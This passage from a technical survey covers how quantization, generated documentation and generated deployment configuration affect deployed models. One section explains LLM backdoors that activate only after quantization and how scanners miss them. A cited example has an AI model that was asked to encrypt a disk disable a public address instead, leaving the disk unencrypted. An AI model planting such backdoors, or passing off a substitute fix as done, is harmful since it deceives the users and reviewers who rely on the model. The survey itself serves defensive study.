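The two worst-affected models, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, are compact designs for phones, where people have the most reason to quantize. An accuracy test would catch those failures but miss the changes in ResNet-50, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. ONNX Runtime's version corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones. About 100 other images changed from one wrong answer to another.

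Where accuracy held up, most of the changed answers were ones for which the original model's top two probabilities were close. In a typical case, the original gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and the converted model reversed the order. Rane used this to build a quick test. Before converting anything, he picked the 200 training images on which the original's top two probabilities were closest. The answer for at least one of these images changed in each of the 40 converted image models that altered 0.5% or more of their answers on the full test, and none changed in the exact conversions. A test with 200 random images detected 95% of the 40.

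This test will almost certainly flag a quantized model, since nearly every 8-bit version changes some outputs. The operator still has to decide how many changes to accept. Results on inputs where the original model was nearly undecided also provide little evidence about inputs where it was confident.

The calibration data matter about as much as the quantization itself. Rane built the 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with the same ONNX Runtime settings but different samples of 256 calibration images, and the two versions disagreed on 3.4% of the test images. An agent that rebuilds a model with new calibration data therefore makes a slightly different model, even if the code is identical.

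Moving a converted model file to other hardware can also change its predictions. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors. Two processors that used the same code for 8-bit arithmetic agreed on all 1,000 test images, while pairs that used different code agreed on 958 to 965. With the 32-bit version, all the processors agreed on every image. Shin tested only one unit of each device, but the pattern was the same for every pair with fixed quantization settings.

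One of Shin's tests produced a much worse silent failure. A Qualcomm NPU accepted an 8-bit ResNet-50 file that Shin had quantized with other software, but did not use the number ranges stored in it. The file compiled and ran without an error, but accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Using Qualcomm's own quantizer restored accuracy to 73.5%. A compiler from another chip company, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer.

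Average accuracy can also hide losses on difficult inputs. When Shin quantized the object detector DETR to 8 bits, it lost 43% of its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors. For small objects the loss was 77% to 85%.

Shin also found that how closely a converted model's internal values matched the original's was a poor guide to its accuracy. Engineers often rank a model's layers by how much quantization noise each adds and keep the noisiest at higher precision. Across 21 layers, this ranking had almost no relation to the effect on accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.03).

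In one comparison, resizing and cropping the images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the 0.12 points lost to quantization. Rane's design deliberately excludes this kind of error by giving every version the same prepared input. An agent usually writes the image-preparation code itself, so it also needs a test that starts from the raw image.

### Refusals in quantized language models

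Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a quantized model that still writes well can also be trusted to refuse them. Kadadekar tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, each in several versions in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, and most also in two common 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ.

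In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. A gain that large from compression suggests that the score, which measures similarity to reference texts, is a weak measure of quality. This weakens the study's claim that the models kept their quality, but an agent might use the same kind of score to approve a conversion.

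The next table uses a second count of refusals, in which another language model judges the answers. "Rejected" means the version failed Kadadekar's combined safety checks.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in points | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
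| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

The number of bits alone can't explain these results, because the 4-bit GGUF versions did far better than AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar treats 5-bit GGUF as the lowest setting that held up, but still recommends testing it.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. For one version of Mistral 7B, the language-model judge and a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled the answers and still found every case in which refusal had collapsed while quality stayed stable.

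Cosine similarity was misleading here as well. Kadadekar compared the direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, before and after quantization. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.97 in every quantized version examined this way, including versions that had largely stopped refusing.

Other studies find smaller or even favorable effects. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, and notes that compression can make a model refuse more as well as less. The results may differ partly because the studies tested different models, since a 1-billion-parameter model has less spare capacity than a larger one. Kadadekar's results don't apply directly to the much larger models that companies run on several GPUs.

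### Bias and factual accuracy

Quantization changes a model's individual answers, even though measures of social bias often look stable afterward. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in one 8-bit and four 4-bit versions. On average, 8-bit quantization significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. The changes went in both directions, so quantization didn't make the models more biased in general. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

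On one conversation test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after conversion, even though the overall bias scores did not change significantly. A classifier judged those responses, and it sometimes reports changes that aren't there. On two multiple-choice tests, which don't need a classifier, 13% to 14% of responses switched. The original model's uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its confident ones.

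The effects also differed between social groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while biased answers about men rose by 7%, so an average over both groups would show little change.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compared five quantization methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Many of its fairness measurements barely changed, although the paper describes the loss of fairness as consistent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.741 on a toxicity test that accounts for fairness across groups, and its quantized versions scored between 0.734 and 0.741. Qwen 2.5 7B improved on a combined measure of stereotyping and language ability under all five methods. Safety declined more, especially in Korean and Arabic, so an English test could miss much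 of the damage. Dynamic methods, which set the number ranges separately for each input, were steadier than static ones, which fix the ranges beforehand.

There is less evidence on factual accuracy. Hua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which quantized models recalled fewer facts and made up more. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested yes/no questions about pictures and found almost no loss of accuracy at 4 bits, with only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. The scores behind the answers could still shift toward those the model gives when it receives averaged image data instead of the real picture. This suggests the model relied less on the picture, even where its answer stayed the same.

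Some of the apparent instability may be lost accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested whether small quantized models change their answers more often when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question. They did, but no more than their lower accuracy would predict. For an ordinary question-answering service, a careful accuracy test may therefore reveal most of the damage. Refusals need a separate test, because accuracy tests don't usually include harmful requests.

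### Models built to change when quantized

Conversion can also change a model in ways an attacker planned. Rounding alters nearly every weight, and someone who controls the training can prepare for that. *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, a 2024 paper by Egashira and colleagues that Kadadekar discusses, showed that a language model can behave well at full precision and become harmful once a user quantizes it. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer. A safety test on the downloaded model would miss the harmful behavior, which the agent's own conversion would then trigger.

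*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a defense for users who lack the original training data and can't retrain the model. The defense quantizes the model, measures how much the weights change, and uses that difference to remove hidden behavior. It doesn't cover backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) that already work at full precision.

Two other defenses also protect against accidental damage. Al Hakim and colleagues estimate how strongly each weight affects safety and fairness, subtract its importance for general ability, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits while reducing the rest to 4. *Q-resafe* (2025) repairs a model's safety behavior after quantization. Some quantization methods adjust the model to fit the data they use, so the paper's tests also vary that data, from ordinary task examples to openly harmful ones. An agent that picks calibration or tuning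 data from an unknown source may therefore make a safe model less safe.

Scanning only the converted model can also miss backdoors. In tests on image classifiers, *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that the only scanner able to detect backdoors at full precision missed them in the 8-bit copies, where the backdoors still worked. An agent that receives a model from an unfamiliar source should scan the original file and then test the behavior of the quantized model.

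### Which tests to repeat

Safety tests done on the original model do not automatically cover the converted copy. Reusing their results is easiest to justify when the conversion keeps 32-bit numbers and the outputs match on a varied set of inputs, as they did in all of Rane's strict conversions. After quantization, the operator needs to repeat the safety tests on the exact file that will run, using the same inference engine and type of hardware. New calibration data or a new chip is a reason to test again. For example, safety results for the original Mistral would not have covered the 8-bit copy that some InferenceBench agents served in its place.

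The tests also have to include enough requests to detect a change. If quantization makes a model comply with 12% of the harmful requests that the original refused, a check with 20 such requests would miss the problem 8% of the time. That 12% is about the smallest fall in refusals among Kadadekar's seven AWQ and GPTQ cases. If the figure is 2.7%, the same check would miss the problem 58% of the time, and the operator would need about 110 requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one change.

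## Studies of machine-written integration documentation

A correctly converted model still gives wrong results if other programs send it the wrong input. The agent that deploys a model often also writes its integration documentation, the instructions that another programmer or agent follows to call the endpoint. These can be a README file, a machine-readable contract or a model card (a page describing a model's training, performance and proper use).

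### How a documentation error becomes a fault

Mistakes in documentation carry over into the programs built from it. Many service contracts are written in OpenAPI, a standard format from which tools can generate client code. Mazhar, Wang and colleagues point out in *OASIS* (2026) that if an OpenAPI file omits a field that the service returns, the generated client has no place for that field.

| What the documentation covers | Example of an error | Effect on the calling program |
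|---|---|---|
| Address and authentication | An old address | Every call fails |
| Input shape | The wrong image size | The server usually rejects the image |
| Input units | The wrong range of pixel values | Valid replies with wrong predictions |
| Output meaning | "Probability of fraud" for a score that measures legitimacy | The program blocks the wrong payments |
| Limits | A maximum length the server can't handle | Short tests pass, but long documents fail |
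| Version | The original model's name for a quantized copy | Users rely on tests of a different model |
| Intended use | No mention that the training data covered only adults | The program uses the model on children |

The error in units is especially easy to miss. Suppose a simple model decides whether a photo shows day or night from its average brightness b, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It calculates a score of 10b − 5 and converts the score into a probability of daytime:

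p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A dark photo with a brightness of 0.2 gets a score of −3 and a 5% probability of daytime, so the model correctly answers "night". But the documentation gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, so the calling program sends the same photo with a brightness of 51, which gets a score of 505 and an almost 100% probability of daytime. Even a photo with a brightness of 1 out of 255, which looks black, gets a 99.3% probability of daytime.

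Every call succeeds and returns a valid label, and daytime photos still get the right answer, so a test with one daytime photo would pass. The server could make the failure visible by rejecting values above 1. A range check wouldn't catch the opposite mistake, sending values between 0 and 1 to a server that expects 0 to 255, because those values are valid on both scales.

The ONNX format has a metadata field for the pixel range, with four possible values: 0 to 255, 0 to 1, −1 to 1, and 16 to 235. The field is optional, according to the ONNX guidance in Debian's source archive. If it is empty, the agent has to find the range in the original code that prepared the model's images.

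### API contracts and user guides

Mazhar and colleagues built OASIS, a program that has a language model draft an OpenAPI file from a service's source code. An agent then sends requests to the running service and corrects the draft where the replies contradict it. They tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 open-source web services. To judge each file, they split it into separate claims, such as "this field is required", and used another program to send requests that could confirm or contradict each claim.

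Requests could test only 58.5% of the claims, and about 97% of those were true. Drafts written from source code alone were nearly as accurate, at 95.5%, but they listed only 73.8% of the fields in the services' replies. After the agent sent requests, the files listed 98.0%. The improvement was largest where the source code didn't declare what a reply contains. For the music server Koel, the share of fields listed rose from 1.4% to 100%.

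The researchers estimate that the checking program is also wrong in about 6.4% of its verdicts. For instance, it confirms any parameter that the service accepts in a request, even one the service then ignores. But the services' existing documentation was often worse. A human reviewer examined 117 cases where that documentation and the program disagreed, and judged the program correct in 107 of them.

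These were ordinary web services, and the same method wouldn't reveal a model's correct pixel range. If the file gave 255 as the maximum, the program would send a larger number, and a server without a range check would accept it. This would show that the server doesn't enforce the limit, but not that the model expects values up to 1.

Agents make more mistakes in written guides. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 292 tasks from open-source projects, each involving a software change or reported gap that might call for new documentation. A language model graded the work against a checklist for each task and agreed with human graders on 93.9% of the 330 items both checked. The best agent scored 47.3 out of 100.

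In a separate audit of 1,267 submissions, 45.5% left out something the reader needed to finish the task, and 36.6% contained technical inaccuracies. Only 6.1% contained fabrications such as nonexistent command options. More often, agents described a real feature incorrectly. For example, version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, uses a new update method by default for new installations, but software installed with version 3 keeps the old method when upgraded. One agent wrote that the new method was the default for both installations and upgrades.

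In 33.1% of submissions, the agent hadn't looked at the decisive evidence and had made a plausible assumption instead. An agent that has seen many image models could guess a pixel range in the same way. The graders didn't run the commands or examples, so they may have missed some errors. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

Agents also rely on documentation to choose tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines 2,214 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common protocol. The description contradicted the code for 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. People wrote some of these descriptions, so the figures don't measure the error rate of machine-written text.

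### READMEs and model cards

Some studies of generated documentation barely test whether it is correct. Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation*, had GPT-5.1 write READMEs for 180 software projects and compared the wording with the originals. For 20 projects, they also checked which of 12 standard sections each README covered and had a language model score it. The scoring model failed 17.5% of the original READMEs but at most 6.25% of any group of generated ones. This may reflect the scoring rules, which reward covering the 12 sections, more than the quality of the originals. The evaluation didn't include running the installation commands, so a README with a broken command could still get a high score.

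*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes MCGenie, a program that uses a language model to write a model card from a model's files and any related paper. The researchers tested it on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. They checked the cards' accuracy by having two other language models compare each section with the files it cited, and a third settle disagreements. By this check, 26 of the 48 cards were entirely correct, and each of the others had one to three wrong sections out of 34. The researchers didn't verify these verdicts by hand.

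In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match its cited source, and about 23% were unsupported guesses. Sometimes the sources conflicted. MCGenie's card for a version of Whisper, citing the related paper, lists the input as audio divided into 80 frequency channels, but the model's configuration file specifies 128. A program that sent 80 channels would probably get an error rather than a wrong transcript.

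MCGenie writes "Insufficient information" when it can't find a fact. As a result, 9 of the 48 generated cards had no instructions for using the model, although all the original cards had them. In an earlier study, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), human-written cards often scored higher for accuracy than generated ones.

Even an accurate model card can omit important information. Hugging Face's training software already writes cards automatically. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that only 3 of 200 randomly sampled cards for fine-tuned language models gave results from more than one training run.

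### Agents following faulty instructions

An agent that reads a faulty README may notice the problem and work around it. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnConda-Bench to test this. The researchers took working READMEs from 323 projects and had language models plant errors in them. One altered README recommends Python 3.6 for a project that needs at least 3.8. Other planted errors include misspelled file paths and steps in the wrong order.

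The benchmark has 4,201 faulty READMEs with 9,471 errors in total. An agent has to name the types of error, suggest fixes and write a script that sets up the project. The setup succeeds if the software builds and its test files run. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Agent | Planted error types found | Reported error types that were correct | Accuracy of fixes | Successful setups |
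|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone, without tools | 80.6% | 37.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| SWE-agent | 85.6% | 46.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 87.5% | 48.0% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 77.5% | 49.5% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

The agents found most of the error types but also reported many that weren't there. Repo2Run, which specializes in setting up software, did best, possibly because it returns to the last working state when a command fails. Even so, fewer than a quarter of its setups succeeded. Many READMEs contain several errors, and a single unrepaired one can stop the installation. The main results don't include runs with the original READMEs, so some of these setups might have failed even with those.

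Newer models would probably do better. But EnConda-Bench can't show whether they notice silent errors, such as a wrong pixel range, because the researchers kept an error planted in a README only if it made the setup fail.

### Package names that don't exist

Installation instructions usually tell the reader to download packages from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python. Language models sometimes invent the names of these packages. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), using 16 models and 576,000 code samples. Churilov (2026), who repeated the study in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports that in the original study commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%. Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 different invented names.

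An attacker can exploit this by asking a model many programming questions and noting the package names it makes up. The attacker then uploads malicious code to the registry under one of those names. Uploading is free and requires only an email address. Later, the model may put the same name in someone's README or installation script. Whoever runs the command installs the attacker's code, and no error appears because the package now exists. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

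Churilov gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models in the original study. The same 104 nonexistent names appeared in all five models' answers, so an attacker could reach users of several models by uploading a single package under one of those names.

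Such uploads happen but seem to be rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have reserved some of the 25 to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

These rates come from models answering questions without tools. An agent that tries to install a package will notice if it doesn't exist, but not if an attacker has registered the name. The risk may also be higher for organizations that run small models themselves, because such models tend to invent more package names, according to *Names Can Hurt* (2026).

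*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares several defenses on eight models. Giving the models retrieved reference information cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some other methods increased the share, one of them to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them. Any check that only confirms a package exists stops working once an attacker registers the invented name, so a list of reviewed and approved packages is safer.

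### When code and documentation share a mistake

An agent that writes both the serving code and the documentation can make the same mistake in both. In the day-or-night example, the agent may wrongly assume that the model takes values from 0 to 255. It then writes code that passes those values to the model unchanged, documentation that specifies them and a test that sends them. Because all three agree, comparing the documentation with the code doesn't reveal the error. To find it, someone has to consult the model's original code or an example with a known answer. MADE also carries this risk, since it writes the service code and the contract in the same phase.

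Language models also make false statements in code comments. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, examined 540 comments that three language models wrote for Java code. About a fifth of the comments by GPT-4, the best of the three, contained false statements. In one case, a model wrote that a function accepted every compression method on a list, but the developer's comment said that only four worked. Nothing in the code indicated this restriction.

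A model's intended use is even harder to infer from code. For instance, the program that serves a skin-disease classifier doesn't show which skin tones the training images covered.

### Checking documentation before release

Deriving the contract from the running service, as OASIS does, works well for finding missing fields and wrong status codes. It costs about one cent per route (a web address combined with a type of request). The agent's test requests can change stored data, so it needs a disposable copy of the service.

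Operators can also have a program run every example in the documentation and stop the release if one fails. Kang and colleagues tried a related method, using a language model to write tests from each code comment and then running them on the code. Tests based on accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests based on inaccurate ones. The results of nine existing methods, including asking a language model whether the comment matched the code, had no significant relationship with the comments' accuracy.

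The expected answers in the examples have to come from the original model, running with its original preparation code. If they come from the new endpoint, running the examples won't expose a shared mistake. In the day-or-night example, one night photo with the original model's answer would be enough to reveal the wrong pixel range. The program also has to compare the answers, not just the success codes.

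A separate reader can find omissions that the writer doesn't notice. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) had a language model rebuild a function from its description and the rest of the source file. The model then compared the result with the original function and used any differences to improve the description. After up to five rounds and a final correction, tests confirmed that the model could write equivalent code from the descriptions of 53.4% of the functions. These descriptions also helped a language model predict the functions' outputs.

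In that experiment, the same model was both writer and reader, and the reader could see the surrounding code. A stricter test for an endpoint would give a different agent only the documentation and ask it to write a working client. The test would also need to compare the client's results with the original model's, because an agent that relies on documentation with the wrong pixel range will write a client that uses that range. None of these studies ran such a test, so the evidence for this remedy is indirect.

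The agent should mark or omit statements that remain untested, like the 41.5% of claims in the OASIS files that no request could check. *Reversa* (2026) cites an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation made language models worse at understanding code, while missing documentation didn't necessarily do so. Because DeployBench's runbooks included false reports of success, each verified statement needs a link to the test that supports it. A signed record of the model's origin can confirm which file is running, but not that its description is correct. For the day-or-night model, a note such as "pixel range assumed, not compared with the original model" would at least show the caller what to check.

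## Security audits of generated configuration and serving software

The agent that documents an endpoint usually also writes the configuration that controls access to it and chooses the engine and model files it runs on. The agent introduces some security faults itself, for example by opening a port to the whole internet, and inherits others from third-party software and files. Most audits of generated configuration cover ordinary cloud services such as storage and networks, not model servers specifically.

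### How much generated configuration deploys

An early benchmark, IaC-Eval (2024), had 458 tasks in Terraform, a widely used language for infrastructure as code. GPT-4 solved 19.36% of them at the first attempt, compared with 86.6% of Python tasks, according to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026).

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested generated files by creating the cloud resources they described. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, wrote files for 153 tasks in AWS's own format. Depending on the model, between 20.8% and 30.2% of the files deployed at the first attempt. When the models could read the error messages and try again, the average rose from 24.6% to 74.8% within 15 attempts. With hints from a cloud engineer, every model passed 90% within 25 attempts. Checking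 syntax was a poor substitute for deploying, since 42.7% of the files with valid syntax failed when AWS tried to create the resources.

Newer models write valid syntax more often, but how often depends heavily on the task. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write 510 files each for 17 small tasks. Of GPT-5.4's files, 85.3% passed Terraform's syntax check and 62% passed planning, in which Terraform works out what it would create. In Shaw's *Compared to What?* (2026), which included much larger systems, only 27% to 35% of the leading models' files were valid.

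### How much passes a security scan

Researchers mostly look for security faults with scanners, programs that compare a file with a list of rules such as "encrypt this disk". In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, generated files passed 75.3% of the individual rules, but only 8.4% of files passed every rule that applied to them. The second figure is much lower because a file fails if it breaks even one rule. If a file had an independent 75.3% chance of passing each of nine rules, it would pass them all about 8% of the time.

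A configuration file can fail a scanner's rule without giving an attacker a way in. Vargas and colleagues used the same scanner, Checkov. Two of the rules that files failed most often required notifications about storage changes and a second copy of the data in another region, but storage without either can still be closed to outsiders. The researchers therefore also ran the scanner Trivy and counted only its findings of medium severity or higher.

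They also varied how much the prompt said about security. Each model wrote 170 files per level of detail, and the table counts those that passed:

| Model | Trivy, security not mentioned | Trivy, general guidelines | Trivy, exact rules listed | Checkov, exact rules listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 valid files | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 | 2 of 106 |
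| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 | 2 of 146 |

A few general sentences in the prompt about encryption and public access greatly improved the results. Listing the exact rules helped Claude and Gemini a little more but hurt GPT-5.4, which wrote elaborate encrypted logging whose parts Trivy couldn't resolve. Four small open models almost never passed either scanner, whatever the prompt. Even when larger models were asked for secure code in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026), 44% of ChatGPT's files and 34% of Gemini's had known security weaknesses.

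An agent can also run the scanner and fix the problems it finds. After one round of repair, the share of GPT-5.4's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of files. However, a repair can leave the reported problem in place. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix an unencrypted disk but instead turned off the server's public address and left the disk unencrypted. A second scan would reveal this, but someone skimming the change might approve it because turning off the public address looks like a sensible security improvement.

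Shaw ran three scanners on 1,196 generated files and got 38,803 findings, of which 11,692 fit a standard category. Networking accounted for 39% of the categorized findings, identity and access for 24%, and logging and encryption for about 18% each. Typical examples are a firewall rule that admits traffic from too many addresses and a role with more permissions than it needs. Of the findings with a severity rating, 18% were high or critical.

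### Generated and human-written configuration

People make these mistakes too. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found overly broad administrator rights in 84.5% of Terraform repositories. A high fault rate in generated files therefore doesn't show that agents are worse than engineers.

For a direct comparison, Shaw ran the same scanners on 634 human-written files. Small files tend to have more findings per resource (such as a server, storage area or network rule), so Shaw compared files of similar size. The 12 model configurations had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with 20 or more, a difference from human-written files that could be due to chance in the larger group. If this pattern is real, the added risk is largest in short files, which reviewers are most likely to approve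 without close review.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote login. Without those prompts, the models still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many findings, depending on the model and on whether Shaw or an outside auditor sorted the prompts. Only 10 to 15 prompts didn't mention security, too few to measure what models do by default.

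The program that counted resources missed some in two formats, which may also have exaggerated the gap. Generated Kubernetes files, for example, appeared to have 29 findings per resource. Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason, but the size-matched comparison appears to mix them, since it covers 999 files and only 836 of the generated files were in Terraform. Files with undercounted resources would be grouped with the smallest files, where the reported gap is widest. In Terraform alone, generated files had 4.60 findings per resource and human-written files had 2.75, a ratio of 1.7. That ratio probably understates the gap, because the generated files were about ten times as large and larger files have fewer findings per resource.

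The human-written files came from three public collections of production-style and reference examples, so they may be tidier than what a busy engineer writes. The evidence still favors them, but by a factor that could be well below three.

### A working configuration with six faults

This example file configures Docker, a program that runs containers, to serve the first section's small Qwen model with vLLM. `hf_EXAMPLE` is a placeholder for a real Hugging Face access token.

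```yaml
services:
  llm:
    image: vllm/vllm-openai:latest
    gpus: all
    privileged: true
    ports: ["8000:8000"]
    environment:
      HF_TOKEN: hf_EXAMPLE
    command: --model Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B --trust-remote-code
```

The server starts and answers correctly, but almost every line needs a change:

| Original | What can go wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| `image: …:latest` | The next download may contain different software | `image: vllm/vllm-openai@sha256:<digest>`, which fixes the exact version |
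| `privileged: true` | Anyone who takes over the container also gains broad control of the machine | Delete the line, since `gpus: all` already gives access to the GPU |
| `"8000:8000"` | The port opens on all of the machine's network addresses | `"127.0.0.1:8000:8000"`, which admits only programs on the same machine |
| `HF_TOKEN: hf_EXAMPLE` | Everyone who can read the file can use the token | Delete the line, since this model is public |
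| No key for callers | Anyone who reaches the port can use the model | `VLLM_API_KEY: ${VLLM_API_KEY:?missing}`, which takes the key from outside the file and stops if there is none |
| `--trust-remote-code` | Python code in the model's repository can run on the server | `--revision <commit>`, which fixes the model version and leaves remote code off |

Callers on other machines then need a gateway that encrypts traffic and checks who they are. The image, fixed at its current version, also keeps any flaws it has until someone updates it.

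Either file would pass a speed benchmark or a smoke test from the same machine. To tell the files apart, the agent has to try things that should fail, such as a request without a key and a connection from another machine.

### Bugs in inference engines

A flawless configuration file still runs software with bugs in it. The study of 929 engine bugs described in the first section excluded reports in which the user had made the mistake, so it covers only faults that an agent would inherit. Liu and colleagues sorted the bugs by cause, and some had more than one:

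| Cause | Bugs | Caused a crash | Caused unexpected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions, such as a wrong algorithm | 432 | 245 | 88 |
| Incompatible hardware, versions or packages | 301 | 237 | 15 |
| Mishandled settings | 242 | 153 | 26 |
| Reading requests or formatting replies | 41 | 16 | 13 |
| Managing memory and devices | 37 | 22 | 3 |

The remaining symptoms were features that didn't work (107 bugs), abnormal performance (53), hanging (35) and silent errors (12). Faulty functions are the most worrying cause because they account for most of the unexpected output.

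In 102 cases, the generated text itself was wrong. It contained garbled characters in 37 cases, made no sense in 20, had the wrong length in 15 and repeated itself in 13. A simple program could catch many of these. In the other 17, the answers changed with the optimization method or the environment even though randomness was turned off. An agent would need reference outputs to notice these changes.

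### Flaws that outsiders can exploit

Some engine bugs let an outsider attack the server, including two in vLLM recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an invalid image could make the server reveal a memory address, which made a second flaw in an image decoder much easier to exploit. Together, the two flaws could let the sender run code on the server. The problem began with version 0.8.3, and version 0.14.1 fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes how a malicious Hugging Face model could run code when vLLM loaded it, but only in Python's optimized mode, which skips the kind of check vLLM relied on. Version 0.22.0 fixed this flaw.

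SGLang has had more security problems. Action1's *CVE-2026-3989* reports that its developers patched three flaws that could let attackers run code. Antiproof then described three more in version 0.5.5 and later, which had no official patch at the time. On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published another six, none of which had a patch at publication. Most could be exploited without a login. Depending on the setup, an outsider could run commands, read local files or copy the model's weights. One flaw revealed API keys on servers where the operator had set only an administrator key, so even a cautious operator could be exposed. CERT/CC advised keeping the service off untrusted networks.

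A flaw in Ollama nicknamed "Bleeding Llama" let an outsider read parts of the server's memory, which could include passwords and other users' conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the fix came out on February 25, about ten weeks before the public disclosure on May 5. Two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows were still unpatched on May 10, so Windows users had to turn the updater off and install the fix by hand.

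A person who installs the same version gets the same flaws, but an agent controls which version it installs and who can reach the server. For instance, one of Antiproof's three flaws can be exploited only if part of SGLang accepts connections from other machines. The agent is also responsible for choosing an outdated release, though not for the bug in it. The agent that picked an old TGI build for Qwen3 got an error, but an old vLLM build with a known security flaw could run without one.

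### Exposed model servers

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. About 48% advertised tool calling, which lets a model trigger actions in other software, so an intruder might be able to do more than generate text at the owner's expense.

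Counts of exposed servers vary widely with the method. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 Ollama servers through the search engine Shodan in April 2026, compared with 1,139 in a search by Cisco Talos the previous September. Part of the increase comes from improvements in Shodan's ability to recognize Ollama. Cyera, the company that disclosed Bleeding Llama, estimated about 300,000. The SentinelLABS total includes every server seen at any point in the 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 servers generated most of the activity.

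These scans count exposed servers, but they don't show whether anyone broke in or whether a person or an agent changed the setting. They do show that many people made this mistake, so an agent that learned from public examples could copy many insecure configurations.

### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can also run an attacker's program. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format whose instructions for rebuilding objects can call any function. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that version 2.6 would use a restricted loader by default. An engine can still turn the restriction off, and one of the six SGLang flaws comes from a fallback that does this.

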